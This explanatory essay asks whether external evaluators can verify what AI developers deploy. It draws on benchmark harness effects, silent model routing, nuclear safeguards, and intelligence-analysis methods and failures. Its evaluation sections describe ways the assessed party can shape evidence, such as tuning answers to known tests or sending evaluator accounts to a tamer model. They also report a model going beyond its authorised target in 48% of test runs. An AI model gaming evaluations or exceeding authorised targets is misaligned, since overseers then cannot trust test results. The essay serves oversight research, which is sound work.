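# Can external evaluators detect what an AI developer has actually deployed?

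## What does an external evaluator need to find out?

External evaluators assess AI systems from outside the companies that built them. They may be auditors, research institutes, government agencies or inspectors. The practice is young, and governments have begun to rely on it. In September 2026, executives of six American technology companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Like weapons inspectors and intelligence analysts, AI evaluators get much of their evidence from the party they are assessing, and what they examine may differ from what is in use.

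A test result from the same month gives an idea of how much the difference can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that sets reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one set of surrounding software and 99.9% with another.

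Engineers call this software a harness. It shows the model each state of the game, passes the model's moves back, and controls what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories into summaries (compaction). The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, but that explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

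OpenAI had complained about the Standard conditions two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

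Which score better describes the deployed system depends on who is using it. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, so the adapter score is probably closer to what those users get, while a business that builds its own software around the model without them gets something weaker. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how the press reported Astra's 99.9% alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

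### The parts of a deployed system

European law already draws the line that this case illustrates. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but does not amount to a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The line has legal weight, since the Act places different duties on those who provide models and those who provide systems, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the rapid pace of AI development has made the definitions harder to settle. For an evaluator's purposes a deployed system is everything that produces the behaviour users meet:

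- the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output
- run settings such as reasoning effort
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation
- context management, meaning the rules for which past messages and reasoning stay in the model's view
- tools and permissions, for instance whether the model may browse the web or run code
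- filters that screen requests and answers
- routing, which decides which model answers a given request
- the application and hosting software around all of these

A developer that runs the service on its own machines can technically change nearly all of this without telling anyone. Whether users find out is mostly up to the developer, and recent practice has been mixed.

The best-documented case concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month or more of complaints to three changes in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and told users in a dialogue box inside the product. On 26 March, it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but because of a bug, the software kept clearing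 it at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. One of the broader evaluations that Anthropic ran afterwards showed a 3% drop in performance from that line. The account mentions no notice to users about the prompt change, and nobody could have given notice of the bug.

The API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, worked normally throughout. An evaluator who tested the same models through the API in early April would have missed the problems in Claude Code.

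Routing can change which model answers a request. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it used classifiers to send requests that showed signs of suspicious cyber activity to GPT-5.2, an older and less cyber-capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* discloses this, but at the time of writing only an early test version of the command-line program notified users when it happened, with other clients to follow within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user of the forum Hacker News complained that the service had slowed down in the middle of a working day, and reported turning on the logs and finding that GPT-5.2 had answered. This is a single unverified post, though it fits OpenAI's description. OpenAI also writes the model name that appears in the log, so a user who distrusts it needs another test. Researchers have built statistical tests that use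 only the model's answers.

Other parts vary by channel or by customer. OpenAI treats the sandboxing in its Codex product as separate from the cybersecurity safeguards on its API. According to OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.2-Codex*, users decide for each project which websites the agent may reach, so two customers with identical weights can run rather different systems. A model can also change over time while keeping its name. TechRadar's *OpenAI hails 1 million Codex downloads but warns limits may be coming* mentions an update to the existing GPT-5.2, announced in February 2026.

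### Correctness, completeness and capability

An evaluator may want to know whether the system the developer declared is the one in use, whether the developer runs others it did not declare, and what the system can do. Each question needs separate evidence.

Nuclear inspectors have long had terms for part of what an external evaluator needs to find out. A state's declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belonged on the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013) told its governing board that it has both the right and the obligation to verify both. In 2024, 137 states had in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had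 remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. The EU (2026) noted similar figures from the following year's report, with 75 states receiving the wider conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The agency has checked what those 63 states declared but has not yet established that their declarations are complete, which is not an accusation against them.

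AI evaluators face the same gap, with far weaker rights of entry. Even if an evaluator could prove that a company's public service runs exactly the model the company says it does, the company's own staff might still use a stronger model that it never announced, or one large customer might get a version with the filters off. A full inventory of the company's models, on the other hand, would not show which of them answered a particular user's request.

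An evaluator who knows which model is running still needs to find out what it can do. Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% across the harnesses and effort settings that ARC Prize tried. A low score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do, given the test conditions and the tester's effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% was an accurate measurement, but it was a poor guide to how the same model performed once it had access to its earlier plans.

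A capability result also doesn't establish what is in use. OpenAI reports on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a new test, against 0% for Astra, and adds that Sol ran "without production safeguards". The 48% therefore describes a different configuration from the one OpenAI offered its users. Such a test can be useful to someone worried about stolen weights or a failed filter, who needs to know how the model behaves without safeguards, but a customer who wants to know how the product behaves needs a different measurement. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure results hold outside the test settings.

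### Access, and who chose the evidence

Evaluators almost always have partial access, which means they are allowed to examine only some of the systems, records, sites and staff that bear on their question. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify access mainly by how much of the model the evaluator can examine. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights and internal computations and train the model further. Grey-box access is between the two and might, for instance, include the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

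Evaluators also need enough time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) treats time as a separate dimension from access to the model and information about it, and combines all three into graded access levels. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

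Black-box testing shows only the combined behavior of a system's parts. If a service refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether the refusal came from the weights, the system prompt or a filter. Casper and colleagues make this point about filters. An evaluator with white-box access could study a set of weights for months and still not know which prompt, filters and routing surround them in service, or whether those weights are in service at all. To find out, the evaluator needs deployment details from the developer, and Charnock and colleagues describe the information that evaluators receive as limited and often unverifiable.

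Deployment documents of this kind are controlled artefacts, meaning objects or records that the assessed party selects, prepares or hands over. Other examples are a special test account, the log field that names a model, and the model's weights if the developer chose which copy to provide. This control lets the developer shape the evidence. For example, Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust a model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

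A developer's control does not in itself show bad faith, since normally only the developer holds a proprietary model's weights and could supply them. Many mismatches between a description and a service also have ordinary causes. Anthropic's lower effort setting was an open trade-off that it later reversed, its memory fault was an accident, and OpenAI's rerouting was a deliberate safety measure that it had documented. A mismatch is deceptive only if the developer means the evaluator to believe something false, for example by sending test accounts to a tamer model than the public gets.

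From outside, all of these can look alike, because in each the service behaves differently from its description. The pattern of the differences might distinguish them. A difference that appears on the evaluators' accounts but not on ordinary customers' accounts is hard to attribute to chance, while a fault that affects only sessions left idle for an hour looks like a bug. Even insiders struggle with this diagnosis. Anthropic, with full access to its own code, needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of its memory fault.

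### What a clean result is worth

An evaluator needs to know how likely a piece of evidence would have been if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio makes this exact by dividing the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds (Arbital, *Bayes' rule*). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability (Simon Fraser University, *Bayes' theorem*).

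Suppose a developer declares that its service runs a certain model, and an evaluator starts with a 50% belief that the declaration is true, which is odds of 1. The developer supplies an artefact for testing. If the declaration is true, the artefact comes back clean with probability 0.95, since tests occasionally misfire. The probability is still 0.90 if the declaration is false, because the developer picked the artefact. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so a clean result raises the odds from 1 to about 1.06 and the evaluator's belief from 50% to about 51%.

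The evaluator could instead draw the sample independently, for example through an ordinary paid account that the developer can't recognise. If the declaration were false, such a sample would come back clean only 20% of the time. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and a clean sample raises belief in the declaration to about 83%.

| Result | Probability if the declaration is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
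|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, developer's artefact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Clean, independent sample | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 83% |
| Failed, developer's artefact | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Failed, independent sample | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 6% |

A clean result on the developer's own artefact barely changes the evaluator's belief, while a failed one lowers it by 17 points. It would take 29 clean artefacts from the developer to match one clean independent sample. That calculation assumes the 29 are independent of each other, which they wouldn't be, since the developer prepared them all.

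The result also depends on the evaluator's initial estimate. An evaluator who began at 20% would end at about 54% after the clean independent sample, so two honest people can read the same test and still disagree about whether to trust the developer. The 83% also concerns only correctness and does not account for the chance that the company runs a second, undeclared model.

In real cases, the evaluator has to estimate probabilities like the 0.90 and 0.20, and most of the argument is about those estimates. Even when a declaration is false, a clean result can be likely without any cheating. While Claude Code had the memory fault, Anthropic tested the builds that it shipped to customers but missed the fault, because an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. An outside evaluator who ran the same tests on the same builds would probably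 have reported a clean result too.

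## How do intelligence analysts turn evidence into a judgement of military capability?

Analysts who assess foreign armed forces have worked with partial and partly staged evidence for far longer than AI evaluators have. They usually want to know what a force could do in a war. They can't observe this in advance, so they infer it from what the force owns, how it trains and what its members tell each other. In an invented example, a country has formed a brigade around a new mobile missile with a range of a few hundred kilometres, and a neighbouring government wants to know whether the brigade could fire it if war broke out this month.

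### What analysts collect

Satellite images are often the first evidence. They show vehicles, garages, fences and building work, and analysts can measure launchers in them accurately enough to tell one type from another. But they show only the outside of buildings and equipment, and an army that knows when a satellite passes overhead can move its launchers indoors.

Intercepted radio and telephone traffic can reveal some of what images leave out, such as orders, unit names and complaints about spare parts. A missile on a test flight also transmits telemetry (measurements such as acceleration and fuel pressure) to its engineers. Foreign analysts who intercept the telemetry can use it to estimate the missile's range, though encryption may prevent this.

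Human sources, such as officers, mechanics and defectors, can report on intentions and on faults that cameras would miss. They can also lie, exaggerate in the hope of payment, or work for the other side. Captured equipment is more reliable evidence. In 1976, a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in a MiG-25. Many Western analysts had thought the plane was an agile fighter, but the specialists who took it apart found a heavy interceptor built for speed. Open publications, such as procurement notices, engineering journals, parade footage and soldiers' online posts, cost the least to collect, but the government under assessment writes or censors many of them.

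Analysts look for different signs depending on the weapon. An air-defence battery has to switch on its radar to track a target, and the frequency and rhythm of the pulses help analysts identify the radar. Submarines return to port for repairs, and analysts can count them there in satellite images. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, so distant seismometers can record it. A mobile missile needs launch vehicles, trucks to carry spare missiles, somewhere to store the warheads, and test flights, so analysts look for these.

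Suppose the images show 12 launchers. If no others are hidden, the brigade could fire at most 12 missiles at once. But if only eight of the launchers work, and the brigade has trained crews for five, its first salvo is five missiles. A second salvo depends on spare missiles and on crews who can reload under attack. The analyst therefore looks for signs of use, such as how often the launchers leave their garages, how long the crews take to set up, and whether they have ever fired a live missile.

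### Heuer's account of diagnostic evidence

By this stage the analyst may have dozens of reports. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought it was a serious mistake to pick the likeliest explanation and then check whether the reports support it. This is the natural next step, and the reports usually will support the explanation. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), still a standard reference, explains why it is a mistake, drawing on cognitive psychology to describe how analysts go wrong. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article published by the CIA, calls Heuer's work widely influential today.

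Heuer's central idea is diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. He gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness, because so many illnesses cause it. The likelihood ratio expresses diagnosticity as a number.

The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* turns this into a procedure, known as ACH, with eight steps:

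1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different backgrounds.
2. List the significant evidence for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
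4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them, keeping a record of it elsewhere.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Go back to the few items that drive the result and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
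8. Name future events that would suggest the estimate is going wrong.

In the first step, Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis merely because no evidence supports it yet. His typical case is deception. A competent deceiver leaves little evidence, so a lack of evidence is a weak reason to rule deception out until someone has searched for it properly.

### A worked matrix

The missile brigade may be ready to fire, it may have real missiles but still be in training, or its launchers may be decoys that the government wants its neighbour to see. The table marks five invented items of evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each of these three hypotheses. Heuer suggests that analysts can also use numbers, so each cell includes the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true.

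| Evidence | Ready | In training | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images show 12 launchers | C, 0.9 | C, 0.9 | C, 0.9 |
| The defence minister says the brigade is ready | C, 0.8 | C, 0.8 | C, 0.8 |
| Intercepts contain launch drills | C, 0.8 | C, 0.6 | I, 0.2 |
| Images show no finished missile store | I, 0.1 | C, 0.6 | C, 0.8 |
| A technician reports faults in the missiles and no live firing | I, 0.2 | C, 0.7 | I, 0.1 |
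| **Number of inconsistent items** | **2** | **0** | **2** |

The launchers and the minister's statement are equally likely under all three hypotheses, so they don't help an analyst choose between them. If each hypothesis starts at one third, multiplying all three by 0.9 and then by 0.8, and rescaling them to sum to one, leaves each at one third, and a hundred more photographs of the same launchers wouldn't change that. An analyst who already believed that the brigade was ready could still count both items as support, along with the drills, and claim three items out of five.

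Heuer makes the same point with a matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing raid in 1993, using evidence he made up for teaching. Saddam Hussein's public statement has no diagnostic value, since he might threaten and do nothing, or promise restraint and then attack. But more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have diagnostic value, because they would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate.

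The missile case depends on the other three rows. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.016 for "ready", 0.252 for "in training" and 0.016 for "decoys". Dividing each by the total gives about 89% for "in training" and a little under 6% for each of the others. This assumes that the hypotheses start with equal odds and that the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Two reports that trace back to the same technician, for instance, would count only once.

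Step six matters here because the conclusion depends so heavily on the technician's report. Suppose the analyst comes to suspect that the other side controls the technician and tells him what to report. His story is then just as likely if the launchers are decoys as if the brigade is in training, so the 0.1 in the last column becomes 0.7. The probability of "in training" drops from 89% to 66%, and that of "decoys" rises from 6% to 29%. "In training" still ranks first by the count of inconsistent items, but the neighbouring government might now want to examine the launchers more closely.

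### Stating probability and confidence

The analyst now has to explain the judgement to someone who hasn't seen the matrix, and words can badly mislead that reader about how likely something is. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that American military planners gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

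American intelligence agencies now tie such words to numbers. Their common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. The original evidence therefore makes it "very likely" that the brigade is still in training, but this drops to "likely" if the technician is under suspicion.

The agencies rate their confidence in the sources and reasoning behind an estimate separately from its probability, as high, moderate or low. An analyst might put a hypothesis at 60% after years of good reporting or after a single rumour, and a new report should move the second estimate much further. Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might therefore write that the brigade is very likely still in training, and add in a separate sentence that confidence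 is low because the judgement depends heavily on one technician.

Colleagues and managers usually change an analyst's draft before it goes out. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, describe the process in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Canadian government. An analyst writes a forecast and consults other experts and officials, and a manager then reviews it. Analysts in the division they studied also gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts, such as nine out of ten for "almost certain", but left the numbers out of the finished reports.

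### How accurate the forecasts are

Those internal numbers made it possible to measure how accurate the analysts' forecasts were, which intelligence organisations seldom do. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in the Secretariat's Middle East and Africa Division, from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the division then established what had happened.

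They measured discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. A forecaster who says 50% every time might be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless because they don't discriminate at all.

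The analysts discriminated very well between events that happened and events that did not. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, and the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes. Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The score breaks down into three parts:

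Brier score = uncertainty of the events − discrimination + calibration error

For the Canadian forecasts this is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Someone who gave the overall frequency of the events as every forecast would have scored 0.240.

The calibration error of 0.016 corresponds to an average gap of about 13 percentage points between the analysts' forecasts and how often the events happened. The gap arose mostly because the analysts were too cautious, so events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast. When Mandel and Barnes shifted the forecasts towards the extremes, for example by turning 75% into 90%, the average gap fell to under 5 points. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

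These figures are impressive, but they cover only 39% of the judgements in the reports. Of the 3,881 judgements, the analysis excluded the quarter that explained past or current events and another 15% that were conditional, in the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". Some of the remaining forecasts used words like "could" or "might" that couldn't be converted into a number, and about a fifth of the numerical ones were too vague to mark as right or wrong. When Mandel and Barnes included these last two groups by giving them middling values, the Brier score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

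The conditional judgements are a bigger problem for anyone interested in capability. The study would probably have excluded both "the brigade could fire within an hour if ordered to", which is conditional, and "the brigade is still in training", which describes the present. If no war comes, the analyst may never find out whether they were right.

The analysts also chose their own questions, and some were probably easy. One published example gives a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most countries don't start wars in any given six months. Mandel and Barnes contrast the 76% of variance that the analysts' forecasts explained with the roughly 20% that the best political experts explained in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but the two groups answered different questions. Mandel and Barnes's data partly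 address the concern about easy questions, because the Canadian analysts became more underconfident as the questions got harder. If easy questions had caused the underconfidence, it should have decreased.

Forecasts are harder to score when agencies express them only in words. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market, where people trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as a forecast. Because the reports gave no numbers, readers had to estimate the probabilities they implied. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* objects that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions about the events, so the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy rather than the reports'. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate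 as the market's.

### Does ACH make analysts more accurate?

Official handbooks in both the United States and Britain include ACH, but for years there was little evidence about whether it worked. An early comparison, by Robert Folker of the US Air Force in 2000, found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Among the 24 people studied, ACH reduced the bias only in those with no experience of analysis, partly because the experienced participants showed less of it to begin with.

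Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a more careful test, reported in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. Fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with 14 months' experience on average, took part during their regular training. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day course in ACH before the test, while the other half used whatever approach they liked.

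The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts had 12 pieces of information about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe. The task therefore had a correct answer, unlike most real intelligence problems. The probability that he belonged to the Conda, the 30% tribe, was 46% by Bayes' rule, compared with 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

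ACH made almost no difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) picked the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). With groups this small, the true effect could be a gain or a loss of 20 percentage points or more, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit, though it makes a large one unlikely.

One likely cause of error is that ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before any evidence comes in. Only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its population share shows that the 12 pieces of information alone support the Conda and the tiny Acanda tribe about equally. Their final probabilities differ mainly because of their population shares. An analyst could enter a base rate as an item of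 evidence in step two, since Heuer tells analysts to include their assumptions, but he gives no rule for how much it should count.

Some habits did improve. Fifteen of the 25 trained analysts checked how much their conclusions depended on their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst, and more of the trained analysts considered which evidence was diagnostic. Other habits got worse, and nine of the trained analysts reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. This weakens one of the main arguments for ACH, that the matrix records how the analyst reached the answer.

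Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's instruction to judge hypotheses by the inconsistent evidence alone, and most added up the evidence on both sides. Defenders of ACH can therefore reply that the analysts weren't really using it. Dhami and colleagues accept that they tested ACH as people practise it, and call for tests of the method as Heuer designed it. But they point out that intelligence organisations change the method too. Analysts following a British defence manual score how likely each item would be under each hypothesis, then add up the scores. Scoring likelihoods is closer to Bayes' rule than Heuer's count is, but adding the scores is a mistake, because an item that is almost impossible under a hypothesis should nearly eliminate it, and in a sum it only lowers the total by a few points.

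Another objection is that the tribe puzzle is too neat. Real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and some of their evidence is false. Dhami and colleagues answer that they see no reason why ACH should help with messy problems if it doesn't help with tidy ones. This isn't quite convincing, because ACH is partly meant to help analysts come up with hypotheses, and the puzzle supplied all four. ACH could also help teams find out where they disagree, as Heuer argued, though there is little evidence for that yet.

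Later experiments used more realistic tasks but found no clear benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In 2020, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability. The ACH group's probabilities followed basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, no better than other participants' did. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Students with and without ACH training rated his guilt similarly, and both groups preferred questions that could clear him to questions that could incriminate him. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the ACH matrix. None of these experiments gave participants an AI assistant, so they are a poor guide to how analysts would perform with one.

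Simpler statistical methods have done better. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, recalibrated the probabilities that analysts had given in the tribe puzzle and combined them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%. An agency could do this without changing how its analysts think, provided that they record their judgements as numerical probabilities.

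Training may also help if it teaches probability directly. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) describes a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Participants did better if they had training in probabilistic reasoning, or worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy. But like the Canadian study, the tournament scored predictions of events that everyone could later check. Analysts can rarely check a judgement about what a missile brigade could do in a war.

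## Why do analysts misread evidence they already hold?

Occasionally a war, an invasion or a new kind of satellite reveals what a rival really had, and historians can compare it with what analysts had concluded. In the best-known cases, the analysts were wrong. In each of the four below, they already held evidence that should have made them less sure of their conclusions. Israeli analysts underestimated their enemy in 1973, and in the other three cases analysts overestimated a rival's strength.

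### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A few weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians began to worry that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compared the projections that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers established by later analysis.

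| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The best evidence behind it was that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and the tests usually succeeded. Analysts inferred that it would deploy the missile widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor, because the SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and ran on a fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long. Continued testing was weak evidence of mass deployment, since the same rocket also launched Soviet spacecraft and was worth testing for that alone.

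The analysts had no launch sites to count, so they based their estimate on factories. They assumed that one plant was building missiles for the low end of their range, and two for the high end. They also relied on Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's announcement in February 1959 that mass production had begun. In a paper that June, the CIA accepted this as fact, although Khrushchev had made many such boasts.

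The agencies looked for the missing launchers, but in April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. Some analysts explained this by pointing out that U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the country. But CIA analysts had estimated from American experience that a large programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and that many workers would probably have left more evidence. The Air Force concluded that the agencies were missing the evidence, and raised its projection for mid-1963 to 700 launchers. The CIA director chose 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter describe as serving the short-term interests of the individual services.

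Satellite photographs and a spy settled the question of the missile gap. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his Western handlers that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was. When the CIA analyst Roland Inlow read this, he recognised that the evidence of missile production and deployment "really hadn't been much". By that summer, satellites were photographing launch complexes, and they also showed that many suspected sites had none.

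In September 1961, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their declassified estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also contains a new forecast of 75–125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force still disagreed and thought there had been about 50 operational launchers that summer, partly because the SS-6 had performed well in tests.

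### Israel, 1973

In early October 1973, Israeli military intelligence could see Egyptian divisions massing along the Suez Canal with bridging equipment and unusually heavy artillery. Syrian forces were gathering opposite the Golan Heights. On 4 and 5 October, Soviet aircraft flew the families of Soviet advisers out of both countries. Israeli military intelligence still judged war unlikely on 5 October. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

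The directorate was working from a theory, which Israelis called "the Concept", that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. The theory had a good basis, as Uri Bar-Joseph recounts in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005). Ashraf Marwan, a very well-placed Egyptian source, had given Israel documents showing that President Sadat thought this way. But in late 1972 Sadat settled for a limited attack, in which his troops would cross the canal and stay under the cover of their own anti-aircraft missiles, so he no longer needed the bombers. The Israeli analysts knew that Egypt lacked them and wrongly inferred that it wouldn't attack.

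Israeli analysts could fit most of the new evidence into the theory. Egypt had announced an exercise, which would bring troops and bridges to the canal just as an attack would. There had also been false alarms. That spring, after warnings of war, Israel had raised its readiness at considerable cost, against the advice of its intelligence chief, Eli Zeira. No war came, which made Zeira's judgement look better than his critics'.

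The departure of the Soviet families was harder to explain as part of an exercise. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers at the start of October arguing that the exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not send them up the chain of command. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, later blamed the directorate's stubborn attachment to the Concept.

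### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, had resumed making chemical weapons, and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, no biological stockpiles or mobile plants, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), often called the Robb-Silberman report, is the fullest official account of what went wrong.

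The nuclear judgement depended heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. They reasoned that the tubes could be used this way and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. But the tubes were identical in dimensions and material to tubes in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

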